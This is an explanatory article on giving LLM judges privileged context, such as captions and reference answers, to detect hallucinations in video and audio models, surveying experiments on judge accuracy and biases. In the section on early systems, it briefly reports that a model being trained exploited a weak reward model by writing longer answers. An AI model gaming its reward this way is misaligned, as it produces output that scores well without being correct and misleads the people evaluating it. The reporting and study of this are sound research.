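# Giving a judge a hidden caption to detect hallucinations in video and audio models

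## What is privileged context, and why would a judge need it?

Video and audio language models take a recording and a question about it, and write an answer in prose. Sometimes the answer mentions an object or sound that is not in the recording, or puts events in the wrong order. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. To count them at scale, they use a second model, the judge, which reads each answer and marks what is false.

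To mark a model's answer, a judge needs something to compare it with. This can be the recording, if the judge can process video or sound, or a written account of it, such as a scene description or a speech transcript. The written account is privileged context when the judge receives it and the model under test does not.

### Who receives what

A captioner, either a model or a person, writes a caption describing what is in the recording. The evaluated model uses the recording to answer a question. The judge compares the answer with the caption.

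| Party | Receives | Usually does not receive | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner | The video or audio, and an instruction to describe it | The answer under test | The caption |
| Evaluated model | The video or audio, and the question | The caption, or anything else reserved for the judge | The answer |
| Judge | The question, the answer and the caption; in some designs also video frames or a reference answer | The video and audio, if the judge is text-only | A verdict on each claim, or a score |

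In an invented example, a short clip shows a woman in a green apron slicing a lemon. A kettle whistles off-screen, and she turns her head. The captioner writes, "A woman in a green apron slices a lime, then turns her head." Asked what happens in the clip, the evaluated model answers, "A woman in a green apron slices a lemon. A kettle whistles, a dog lies at her feet, and she turns her head."

A claim is one statement that can be true or false of the clip, and that answer makes five: the apron, the lemon, the kettle, the dog and the turn of the head. Four are true and the dog is a hallucination. The captioner also made two mistakes, calling the lemon a lime and leaving out the kettle. When the answer and the caption differ, a judge that has only the caption cannot tell which is wrong.

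### Hallucination and omission

Research on text first used "hallucination" to mean output that was nonsensical or strayed from its source, according to Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. Work on images used it more narrowly, for described objects that are not in the picture. Sun and colleagues widened it to include false attributes, relations and surroundings. For video, *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts any described scene, object or event that is absent from the footage, and any misreading of one that is present, such as writing "lime" for the woman's lemon.

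An omission is something that does happen in the recording and that the answer leaves out. Usage varies here. *SmartSight* (2025) lists missing segments alongside misidentified actions and fabricated scenes, as errors of one family. Lee and colleagues measure them separately, and their two rates show why that is sensible:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{invented or misread events in the description}}{\text{all events in the description}}$$

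$$\text{omission rate}=\frac{\text{real events missing from the description}}{\text{all real events in the video}}$$

Both are averages over many descriptions, but hallucination is a share of what the model wrote, while omission is a share of what it should have covered. A model can therefore improve on hallucination by writing less. Sun and colleagues concede that short or evasive answers can score well on their hallucination benchmark. *Vript* (2024) guards against this by combining precision (how much of the description is right) and recall (how much of the video it covers) in one score.

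Models can hallucinate and omit events in the same description. Lee and colleagues spliced clips from other sources into 1,000 videos to make 9,000 composites, then asked models to describe them. Among the open models, at least 70% of descriptions contained a hallucination, and nearly all omitted at least one event from the original video. Overall, the descriptions omitted more than half of the original events.

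The judge also needs different information from the caption to catch each error. Catching a hallucination requires evidence about whatever the answer claims, while catching an omission requires a list of everything in the recording. A judge using the caption above could never fault a model for failing to mention the kettle.

### Why the answer alone is not enough

A judge that reads only the answer can catch a contradiction between two sentences or a claim that breaks a well-known fact, but it can't catch an ordinary event that didn't happen in the clip. Suppose an answer describing a kitchen scene says "a kettle whistles", which is true, and "a dog lies at her feet", which is false. Both are plausible in a kitchen and fit the sentences around them, so the judge can't tell from the wording which one is false.

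Video models may be especially prone to such inventions. Lee and colleagues trace many errors to what they call a narrative prior, a learned bias towards a coherent storyline over what the frames show. In one example, a model describing a resort commercial made up a transition to join two unrelated events. This makes the answer read better, so a judge that relied on plausibility might well reward it.

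Yes/no questions avoid the problem, because a program can mark them from an answer key. But they miss a lot, since *SmartSight* reports that video models tend to hallucinate more in open-ended writing than in multiple-choice tests. Evaluations therefore often use both formats. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) marks 409 yes/no questions using the official answers of the EventHallusion benchmark, and has a language model check 302 free-form descriptions against the event that annotators recorded for each video. General ability scores can't replace hallucination tests. In the comparison in *Beneath the Scores* (2026), the EVA system had the best results on two tests of video understanding but did poorly on two tests of hallucination.

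Someone or something has to go through the footage, but with a caption this only has to happen once. The judge can then check each new answer, from any model and to any question, just by reading text. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) built a large training set this way in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, described each video from ten evenly spaced frames, and ChatGPT then scored answers by reading the descriptions.

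They put the cost of scoring at under $20, at $1.50 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge). Grading directly with GPT-4V would have cost $30 per million, and Sun and colleagues had paid $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons. Those are 2024 prices, and the $20 seems to leave out the captioning, since it uses the text model's rate. The savings still explain the method's appeal, which grows with the number of answers per video. The drawback is that the caption misses whatever ten silent frames fail to capture, such as the sound of a whistling kettle.

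### Where the term comes from

The term "privileged" comes from machine learning theory, where it described information that helps a learner. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, introduced the idea as "learning using hidden information" in an afterword to the second edition of *Estimation of Dependences Based on Empirical Data*. *A new learning paradigm* (2009) replaced "hidden" with "privileged" because the new word "better reflects the core idea".

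*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) formalizes the idea. An ordinary learner trains on pairs $(x, y)$, an example and its label. Here a teacher adds a third item, $x^*$, so the learner trains on triplets $(x, x^*, y)$. It must still learn a rule that uses only $x$, because $x^*$ is available only during training. In one example, $x$ is a biopsy image, $y$ is cancer or no cancer, and $x^*$ is the pathologist's written report. Surgeons cannot wait for a report in the middle of an operation, but reports on past images could help train a classifier that uses only images.

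Learning theory gives a reason to expect a gain. If some rule separates the training examples without error, the bound on its future mistakes shrinks roughly as $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of examples. If no rule does, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and it takes about 100,000 examples to match what 320 achieve in the error-free case. A teacher who could tell the learner how badly the best possible rule misses on each example would restore the faster rate. Real teachers don't know this, so $x^*$ serves as a practical substitute.

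*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) applied the term to automatic grading. It defines privileged information as material that makes the grader's task easier and that only the grader has, not the candidate being graded. The paper uses the term but not the theorems, because its graders are not trained. Vapnik's learner has the extra material during training but not at the test, whereas here the grader has it during the test and the candidate does not.

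Zhou and colleagues' examples of privileged context include worked solutions, grading guidelines, earlier ratings and search results. For other media, they suggest detailed image captions, audio transcripts and "target sub-clips" of long videos. Such material brought graders closer to human ratings in their experiments, but those covered only text and still images, so the transcripts and sub-clips are untested. Text is privileged only if the candidate doesn't see it. For hard mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues also gave the candidates hints taken from the worked solutions, which meant those hints were no longer privileged.

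### Captions, reference answers and guidelines

A judge's prompt can include several kinds of privileged context at once. For example, the template that Zhou and colleagues used for questions about images has separate fields for an image description, a guideline and a reference answer. Their grader also received the image.

A caption describes the content without regard to any particular question, so a judge can use the same caption to check answers to "What is she slicing?" and "Is there an animal in the room?". A reference answer applies to only one question. For example, "A lemon" answers the first question but doesn't help the judge check an answer to the second.

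A judge uses a grading guideline to decide how to weigh what it finds. The one in that template is that a correct response should preferably be concise, which is not a fact about any image. Guidelines and reference answers can overlap a little, however. Another sample guideline from Zhou and colleagues has the grader check that an omelette recipe mentions a splash of cold water, which is really part of a reference answer.

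A good reference answer is the most direct evidence a judge can have, but it helps less when the answer being tested is long. Zhang and colleagues complain that the standard video question sets of their time had one-word reference answers, which were too short for detecting hallucinations in longer text. For example, a model can correctly name a fruit and then mention a dog that isn't in the video. A caption might help the judge check such additions.

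A caption and a reference answer are not always independent sources. Zhang and colleagues gave their judge both, but ChatGPT had written the reference answers from the captions. If a caption wrongly described a lemon as a lime, the reference answers would probably contain the same error.

### Early systems

The practice began as a workaround for judges that could not process images. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the image model LLaVA and used a text-only version of GPT-4 to grade its open-ended answers. The researchers described each photograph to GPT-4 using captions and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each. LLaVA answered each question from the photograph, and GPT-4 wrote its own answer from the text. GPT-4 then received the question, the text and both answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 10.

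On 90 questions about 30 photographs, LLaVA scored 85.1% as high as the text-based answers. The rating covered helpfulness, relevance and level of detail as well as accuracy, so it was not specifically a test for hallucination. For a harder set of 24 images, people wrote the descriptions by hand, including details such as the brand of yogurt in a refrigerator.

In June 2023, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* proposed GAVIE, an evaluation method that avoids the bottleneck of human-written reference answers. But a few months later, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark that used them, giving text-only GPT-4 a thorough human answer and the names of the objects in each image. For the two models they checked, GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether a response contained a hallucination.

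Sun and colleagues also extended the use of captions from testing to training. A reward model is a judge whose scores steer another model as it learns. Their reward model received the image, but it began as a copy of a model with poor grounding in images and sometimes missed hallucinations. The model being trained exploited this by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues therefore added five human-written captions to the reward model's input, both when it was trained and when it was used. The trained model scored 2.1 on their hallucination benchmark, against 1.8 with an ordinary reward model. The whole improvement can't be attributed to captions, because the new method also penalised long answers and wrong choices.

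Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to video in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*. They cut each video into segments of up to 20 frames, had a model describe each segment, and joined the descriptions into what they called a narrative. A judge with both the video and the narrative then picked the better of two answers. In their weightlifting example, the man succeeds at every lift in the narrative, and the judge rejected an answer in which he struggles. The reward model trained on these choices worked without the narrative, so the narrative was privileged in a sense close to Vapnik's original one.

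The same model wrote the answers, wrote the narrative and did the judging, so anything it misread in the footage could appear in all three. Zhang and colleagues doubted that such a model could assess its own factual accuracy, and they split the roles, using GPT-4V to write the captions and ChatGPT to grade from the text alone.

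## How much does extra context improve a judge, and when does it do harm?

Researchers can measure how much a caption helps a judge by having the judge grade the same answers with and without it, then comparing both sets of verdicts with human ones. Zhou and colleagues ran this test on still images. Most of the other controlled experiments use text, and in one of them, correct context made the judge much worse.

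### Captions and reference answers on image questions

Zhou and colleagues used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by a human expert. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answered every question. About five people compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings. A grader, either Gemini 1.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, then compared each pair eight times, alternating the order of the answers. The grader always received the image. Depending on the condition, it also received a caption, a grading guideline, a reference answer or some mix.

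The figures below are Spearman rank correlations. They measure how closely the grader and the people agree on the order of the pairs, from the strongest preference for one model's answer to the strongest preference for the other's. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

| Context besides the image | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
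| Caption | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Caption and guideline | 0.357 | 0.385 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and caption | 0.508 | 0.582 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

The caption added between 0.04 and 0.07 when the judge had no reference answer, and less than 0.02 when it had one. The reference answer on its own added 0.21 for Flash and 0.30 for Pro. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to relevance, since the caption was written without the question in mind.

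The grader had the image in every condition, so the table shows how much a caption helps a judge that can already see the image. A caption might help a text-only judge much more. The gain from reference answers may be somewhat inflated because the human raters also saw those answers, so some of their agreement with the grader could come from relying on the same text.

It is also unclear who wrote the captions. Zhou and colleagues report in one passage that a language model described each image and people then edited the descriptions for accuracy, but in another they mention only descriptions by Gemini 1.5 Pro. If Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the captions alone, then it gained 0.07 as a grader when it was given its own description of an image it already had as input. If people corrected the captions, part of the gain comes from human knowledge, and a fully automatic pipeline would probably gain less.

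The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of the guidelines, and this discrepancy is more worrying. In one, the guidelines were written to favour correctness over length. In the other, a model distilled them from the human ratings of each question, the same ratings that the grader's score depends on. The caption-only and reference-only rows avoid this problem.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at why the grader made mistakes. They counted how many of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors a grader would have made by following only one bias.

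| Bias | Share of errors without privileged context | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (prefers the longer answer) | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| Self-preference (prefers its own answer) | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| Formatting (prefers markdown) | 20.0% | 9.1% |

With the context, verbosity and formatting bias accounted for smaller shares of the grader's errors, while the share from self-preference stayed about the same. The total number of errors fell too, so the grader may still have made fewer errors in its own favour. The totals may also be tiny. The percentages would fit 30 errors without the context and 11 with it, in which case a single verdict moves a share in the second column by nine points. Still, Ahn and colleagues had one model answer, caption and judge in their work on video, and this result gives some reason not to do that. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a different model may have to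 do the grading.

Extra context also helped judges on text. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%, with the largest gain on the hardest chat questions. On olympiad mathematics, worked solutions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with expert graders by 0.37, to 0.71.

All these judges are models from 2024, now several generations old. A newer model may extract enough from the image to make the caption redundant, so these gains are a poor guide to how much a caption would help a current judge.

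### What a source document adds

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the company Hosho, tested newer judges on seven text datasets. Their main experiments varied only whether the judge could read the material the answer was supposed to stick to, and kept the judge, its instructions and the scoring fixed.

In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system under test retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to tell. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

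For a more systematic measure they used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have labelled whether a source document supports each claim. The score is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{unsupported claims flagged}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}+\frac{\text{supported claims left alone}}{\text{all supported claims}}\right)$$

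Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document. A judge that flags every claim or none would score 0.5. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Flash, but without the document the choice of judge changed the score by at most 0.022. Much of the improvement from adding the document came from fewer false accusations, as the share of supported claims wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%.

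The source did not always help. It added almost nothing on long-document summaries (0.689 to 0.700), and in translations from English into German and Russian it reduced the share of errors that the judge found by 7 to 11 points. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for them lies. With the source, the share of errors found fell by 0.10 on average where all the evidence was in the answer itself, as with bad grammar, and rose by 0.21 where it was all outside the answer. This is encouraging for the use of captions, because the evidence that a model invented a dog in a kitchen scene also lies outside the answer.

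One reason for caution about the paper is that most of the quantitative predictions Kumar and colleagues derived from its theory, which comes from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisms), failed. Of 81 predictions that they wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met the bar they had set. They kept the record in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when the predictions were written. Some results also depend on a small language model used to match a judge's complaints to errors that people had marked. On one dataset, the source raised the share of errors found by 26 points under a generous matching rule but lowered it by about 3 under a strict one. The LLM-AggreFact scores are more reliable evidence because they don't need this matching.

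### When a correct reference misleads

Many evaluation teams already have a reference answer for each test item and could give it to the judge. Kumar and colleagues tried this on FRANK, a set of news summaries with human labels for each sentence and a human-written reference summary for each article. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 632 sentences with the article, the reference summary, both or neither.

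| What the judge could read besides the summary under test | Correct sentences falsely accused | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error. Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference summary lowered it by 0.160, erasing 82% of the gain. The judge found 93% of the real errors with both texts, compared with 84% with the article alone, but only because it flagged more sentences, whether or not they contained errors.

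The reference summary was correct, but a correct summary can still mislead a judge if it omits facts from the article. Suppose an article reports that a storm closed a bridge and two schools. The reference summary mentions only the bridge, and the summary being tested mentions the schools. Both are accurate, but a judge that treats the reference as its evidence finds no support for the schools and reports a hallucination. Kumar and colleagues suspect that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they did not test that explanation.

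Questions with a single answer gave the opposite result. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from HaluEval, a hallucination dataset, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with the supporting passage added, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the passage. Part of the gain from the reference arises because right answers repeat it, which makes them easy to recognize. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

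Three runs of each experiment gave nearly the same numbers, but the evidence comes from one judge and one dataset of each type. The question-answering comparison was an exploratory addition.

The two results are consistent if the judge draws conclusions from what its context leaves out. A summary may draw only on its article, so a statement with no basis in the article is an error. A reference answer such as "1912" is also enough to judge by, because any other year is wrong. But a reference summary leaves out many true things, so the judge can't conclude that the schools stayed open just because the summary doesn't mention them closing. Context that describes the content gives the judge evidence, while a reference that is only one of many acceptable answers can mislead it, even when every word is true.

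A judge may even produce such a reference itself. When Kumar and colleagues removed the question from the HaluEval prompt and left only the answer, balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, though they had predicted otherwise. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers as hallucinated with the question and 20% without it. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark down any that differed, but this is a guess because the two prompts also differed in wording.

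### Wrong, surplus and partial material

A pipeline that pairs thousands of videos with thousands of captions will sometimes attach the wrong one. Kumar and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in text by giving the judge the source document of a different item, similar in length and type. On answers that people had found free of errors, complaints rose from 12.4 per answer with no document to 20.9 with the wrong one. The right document brought them down to 7.5. (The counts are high partly because they pool complaints from three runs of the judge.)

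The wrong document also raised the share of real errors found, from 61% to 76%, even though it contained no information about those errors. The judge flagged more text overall, and some of the extra flags happened to be on real errors. A team that tracked only the number of hallucinations caught would therefore have mistaken the mix-up for an improvement.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports a milder effect. Adding completely irrelevant information to requests that judges were grading for safety changed most judges' performance by close to zero. This could be because a judge of safety can ignore a stray paragraph, while a judge looking for unsupported claims will find that nearly every claim lacks support in the wrong document. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines reference answers that are themselves false, which neither experiment included.

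Extra material did less harm than wrong material. When Kumar and colleagues put the right document among ten irrelevant ones, the share of errors found fell from 92% to 87%. The judge also did not need the whole document. In a test on 166 answers, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source. Given only those sentences, the judge still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text, with slightly more false accusations. Removing those sentences and leaving the other 89% nearly tripled the false accusations. By analogy, a long video caption that covers everything except the moment in question could be worse than a short one that includes it.

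They also numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. This cut false accusations from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge still caught almost as many real errors. On long documents, having the judge restate the source in its own words before grading lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665. Restating the grading instructions instead did at least as much harm, so the drop may have come from the extra step rather than from lost detail. The result may therefore not count against captions, which also restate their source.

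The judge doesn't have to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built one from an entailment model, a small classifier that predicts whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. When it compared each claim with the source sentences, it caught 93% of errors, against 92% for the language model, and wrongly flagged a quarter fewer correct claims. But on summaries, which reword their sources, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones. Captions and answers about a video will almost always differ in wording, so using an untuned entailment classifier to compare them is risky.

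False accusations matter more when a system acts on them. In another set of experiments, a model revised its answers in response to the judge's complaints, and a program checked the results. On a test of following instructions, the answers met 84% of the requirements before revision. After feedback from a judge that could not see the requirements, they met only 70%. They met 87% when the model was told to revise without any feedback, and 88% after feedback from a judge that could see the requirements.

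On question answering, a judge that saw the question but not the source lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 73%, though telling the model to revise without feedback did nearly as much harm. When the judge also saw the source, the gain was only about one point with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but about 16 points with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Telling the judge how to use a reference

A reference helps more if the judge gets instructions for using it. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on choosing the better of two text responses. The test used five datasets with human preferences, and GPT-4o wrote the references. With two existing prompts, the models agreed with people 72.3% and 72.5% of the time. Adding a reference, with little guidance on its use, raised these figures to 74.0% and 74.8%.

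Their own prompt, RefEval, instructs the judge to check facts against the reference and assess how closely each response matches its quality. It reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt of theirs without a reference. So the reference added about two points with the older prompts and more than five with RefEval's explicit instructions.

Weaker judges gained the most. Mistral-7B went from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. GPT-4o improved by less than a point when it judged with a reference it had written itself. When it was asked only to pick the response more similar to that reference, it did about two points worse than with no reference.

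A better reference could still help a strong judge. On a deliberately tricky dataset, GPT-4o scored 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with references it wrote itself, and 88.4% after people corrected those references. If captions work the same way, a strong judge will gain little from a caption written by a model no better than itself, and more from one that a person has checked.

Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, used a privileged judge to train a model to solve mathematics problems in 18 languages. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared two solutions in the target language and chose the one closer to an English solution that the model in training did not see. To test the judge, they recombined the reasoning and final answers of correct and incorrect solutions:

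| Choice facing the judge | Accuracy without the English solution | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning and right answer, or faulty reasoning and wrong answer | 76.4% | 85.8% |
| Sound or faulty reasoning, both with wrong answers | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| Sound or faulty reasoning, both with right answers | 81.1% | 77.2% |

When both final answers were wrong, the judge did worse than chance without the reference and clearly better than chance with it. When both were right, the reference made the judge less accurate. Perhaps a judge checks the reasoning less carefully when the final answer matches the reference. With video, a judge might likewise check the details less carefully when an answer agrees with the caption on the main event.

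The reference also made the judge's rankings more consistent. Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, so the three can't be ranked. Sutawika and colleagues found fewer of these cycles with the reference, however many solutions they compared. Shi and colleagues found that agreement between judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% with a reference. Consistency is useful when ranking models, but judges that share a reference can also share its mistakes. The trained model gained little from the privileged judge, averaging 64.6% accuracy with it and 63.5% with an ordinary judge.

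The RefEval prompt includes an instruction to discourage content "that goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output". This is sensible when a response should be brief, but it would be dangerous in a test for hallucination. If the reference were the kitchen caption from earlier, which leaves out the whistling kettle, a judge following the instruction would penalise a model for correctly reporting the kettle.

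### When the answer is itself a caption

For a narrow question such as "What is she slicing?", a caption is evidence, good or bad. If the prompt is "Describe the clip", the evaluated model and the captioner have done the same task, so the caption is also one of many acceptable answers. Its statements are still evidence about the clip, but its omissions mostly reflect the captioner's choice of details.

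In video, the counterpart of the news article is the recording itself, and a short caption is closer to the reference summary. So we can't use the jump from under 0.6 to nearly 0.8 on LLM-AggreFact to predict how a caption will affect a judge. A longer, more thorough caption is closer to the article, but a model can always mention something the caption omits. Showing the judge the recording as well may not fix this, since the judge on FRANK had the article and was still misled by the reference.

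Yet on still images, a reference caption has helped in this situation. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 human choices between pairs of detailed image descriptions and tested how well automatic judges agreed with those choices. The judge that agreed best was a vision-language model given a human-written reference caption.

The judge's task was easier than FRANK's in some respects. The judge chose between two descriptions, so a gap in the reference could count against both. The reference captions were long and carefully written. People also favored descriptions that covered more of the image, and a thorough reference is useful for checking coverage. None of this shows that the judge would be right about any single claim. Cheng and colleagues also found that expert annotators sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o described, so even a careful human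 caption can have gaps.

Some prompts are written to limit how much the judge relies on the caption. *Does Synthetic Layered Design Data Benefit Layered Design Decomposition?* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to grade image captions, and tells it to treat the image as "the primary source of truth" and the reference caption "only as a semantic reference". This is the right order of priority for a judge that can see the image, but a text-only judge cannot follow it.

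*Omni-Captioner* (2025), a paper on detailed captioning of video with sound, describes the same difficulty. Its benchmark turns a reference description into a fill-in-the-blank text, which can penalise a model for getting a detail wrong. Invented content is much harder to score, because a detail missing from the reference may still be in the recording.

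## How does a judge check an answer against a caption?

A judge that uses a caption as evidence usually splits the answer into claims, finds the part of the caption relevant to each claim, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned, and turns the labels into a score. An entailment model uses the same three labels.

In the kitchen example, where the caption has a lime in place of the lemon and leaves out the kettle, the evaluated model answered, "A woman in a green apron slices a lemon. A kettle whistles, a dog lies at her feet, and she turns her head." A careful judge would label the five claims like this:

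| Claim in the answer | Relevant part of the caption | Label | In the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman wears a green apron | "A woman in a green apron" | Supported | True |
| She slices a lemon | "slices a lime" | Contradicted | True |
| A kettle whistles | None | Not mentioned | True |
| A dog lies at her feet | None | Not mentioned | False |
| She turns her head | "turns her head" | Supported | True |

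Every label here correctly describes how the claim relates to the caption, but the real kettle and the invented dog get the same label because the caption mentions neither. A more capable judge would produce the same table, since it could only tell the kettle from the dog by guessing or by consulting something other than the caption.

### Splitting the answer and finding the evidence

The amount of text checked at once affects the result. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) compares models' descriptions of videos with human captions one sentence at a time. Sentences are easy to separate, but a long one can mix true and false claims. The second sentence of the kitchen answer contains a supported claim, a true claim that the caption omits, and an invented one. Because the caption doesn't support all of it, the sentence counts as one error, as it would if all three claims were false.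 The first sentence fails because of the lime, so an answer with one false claim in five would fail on both of its sentences.

Lee and colleagues use events instead in NOAH, a benchmark of spliced videos. An event is an action and the people or objects involved. They instruct the judge to skip static backgrounds, spatial arrangements, minor attributes such as colour, on-screen text and inferred emotions. The judge writes a one-sentence justification for each remaining event, then reports a count. It accepts paraphrases and events that the reference strongly implies, but not substituted objects, so "cuts up a lime" could pass for "slices a lime" but "slices a lemon" could not.

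These exclusions protect a model from penalties over details that annotators rarely write down, even when the model invents them. They are also hard to apply. "A dog lies at her feet" could be a spatial arrangement, which the judge should skip, or a new participant, which the prompt tells it to flag. The whistling kettle is more clearly an event, so a judge following these instructions could plausibly flag the real kettle and ignore the invented dog.

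For the second step, Rawal and colleagues give the judge the whole human caption and have it report which sentence supports each claim, if any does. A person can then easily audit a verdict by looking up the cited sentence. Citing a sentence may also make the verdicts more accurate, since a similar requirement to cite the source reduced false accusations in Kumar and colleagues' text experiments.

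### Two rules for claims that the caption does not mention

A strict rule treats an unmentioned claim as a hallucination. Lee and colleagues' prompt follows this rule for events, and Rawal and colleagues follow it for sentences. A lenient rule counts only contradictions. The two rules give very different results for the kitchen answer:

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
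| Claims marked as hallucinations | Lemon, kettle, dog | Lemon | Dog |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| False accusations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lenient rule gets the rate exactly right for this answer, but only because its two mistakes cancel out. It counts the real lemon as a hallucination and misses the invented dog. If a benchmark published only the rate, readers wouldn't see either mistake.

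Suri, Baskar and Manocha (2026) use a lenient judge to evaluate *FRAMES2LORA*, a method that converts a video into a small set of extra model weights so that a model can answer questions without the frames in its input. To measure how much quality is lost, they have a text-only judge score each description from 0 to 5 by how fully it covers a reference caption. They instruct the judge to "penalize only direct contradictions or missing reference facts". The judge counts a contradiction only when the two texts cannot both be true, and it records notable extra details separately, without a penalty.

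For questions, the judge first extracts the answer from the model's response, then compares it with the reference answer. This matters because the converted models were wordy. On one set of questions about everyday activities, the smaller model's word-overlap score fell from 0.197 to 0.023 after conversion, while the judge's score rose slightly, from 0.524 to 0.541. The judge could find a correct answer inside a long response, as Suri and colleagues needed. But the model might also hallucinate in the surrounding text, such as by mentioning a dog that isn't there, and the judge doesn't compare that text with the reference answer.

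On 200 examples, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.823 with human judgements. This supports using the judge to measure coverage and correct answers. It is weak evidence that the judge detects hallucinations, because the judge is instructed to excuse invented details unless the caption contradicts them. People describing a kitchen don't write "there is no dog", so a caption will rarely contradict an answer that invents one.

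About two-thirds of the errors that Rawal and colleagues counted were sentences that the human caption neither confirmed nor contradicted, and only a third were contradictions. A lenient rule would not have counted the unconfirmed sentences as errors. Their share also grew as models improved, mainly because better models contradicted the caption less often. A strict score for a good model therefore depends heavily on claims that the judge could not check.

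Some claims that the caption doesn't mention are true. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a flower in the background, which a model might report and the human captioner might leave out. They asked 26 graduate students to watch clips and say whether they agreed with the judge's verdict on each sentence. Average agreement per clip was 91.26%. The most common disagreements were over visual descriptions that the judge had marked as hallucinations but the students found in the video.

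The 91% agreement is reassuring about the judge overall, but it covers both accepted and flagged sentences. Most disagreements were over flagged sentences, so the judge's flags were probably less reliable than the overall figure. The students also saw each verdict before giving their own, which may have nudged them towards agreeing. Rawal and colleagues defend the strict rule as conservative, since a sentence that passes is very likely to be true. That is useful when a wrong description could hurt someone, but less so in a ranking, where the rule can penalise the model that correctly describes the most detail.

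An evaluation can report contradicted and unmentioned claims separately. If the caption contains no mistakes and the labels are right, the true hallucination rate is at least the contradicted share and at most the contradicted and unmentioned shares combined. For example, if 10% of a model's claims are contradicted and 30% are unmentioned, the rate is between 10% and 40%. This range is wide because the caption can't settle the unmentioned claims, and a more complete caption would narrow it.

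### Scoring hallucinations and omissions

The simplest score is the share of claims that fail. ARGUS uses a more elaborate one because it also penalises events told in the wrong order. Its judge, GPT-4o by default, sorts each sentence of the model's description into one of three types: a summary, a visual description or an action. The costs are then as follows:

- A sentence that the human caption does not support costs 1, whether the caption contradicts it or leaves it open.
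- A supported summary or visual description costs nothing.
- A supported action costs nothing in itself, but each pair of actions in the wrong order adds 0.1.

A program searches for the alignment between the two texts with the lowest total cost. If an action is so far out of place that its order penalties would exceed 1, the program can charge it 1 as a content error instead. This keeps a single bad match from making many correctly ordered actions look wrong. The total is then divided by the highest cost the description could have incurred:

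$$\text{ArgusCost-H}=\frac{\text{lowest total cost}}{(n-d)+\lambda\,\dfrac{d(d-1)}{2}}\times 100$$

Here $n$ is the number of sentences in the description, $d$ is the number of supported actions, and $\lambda = 0.1$ is the order penalty. There are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of supported actions, and all of them would be in the wrong order if the model described the events in reverse.

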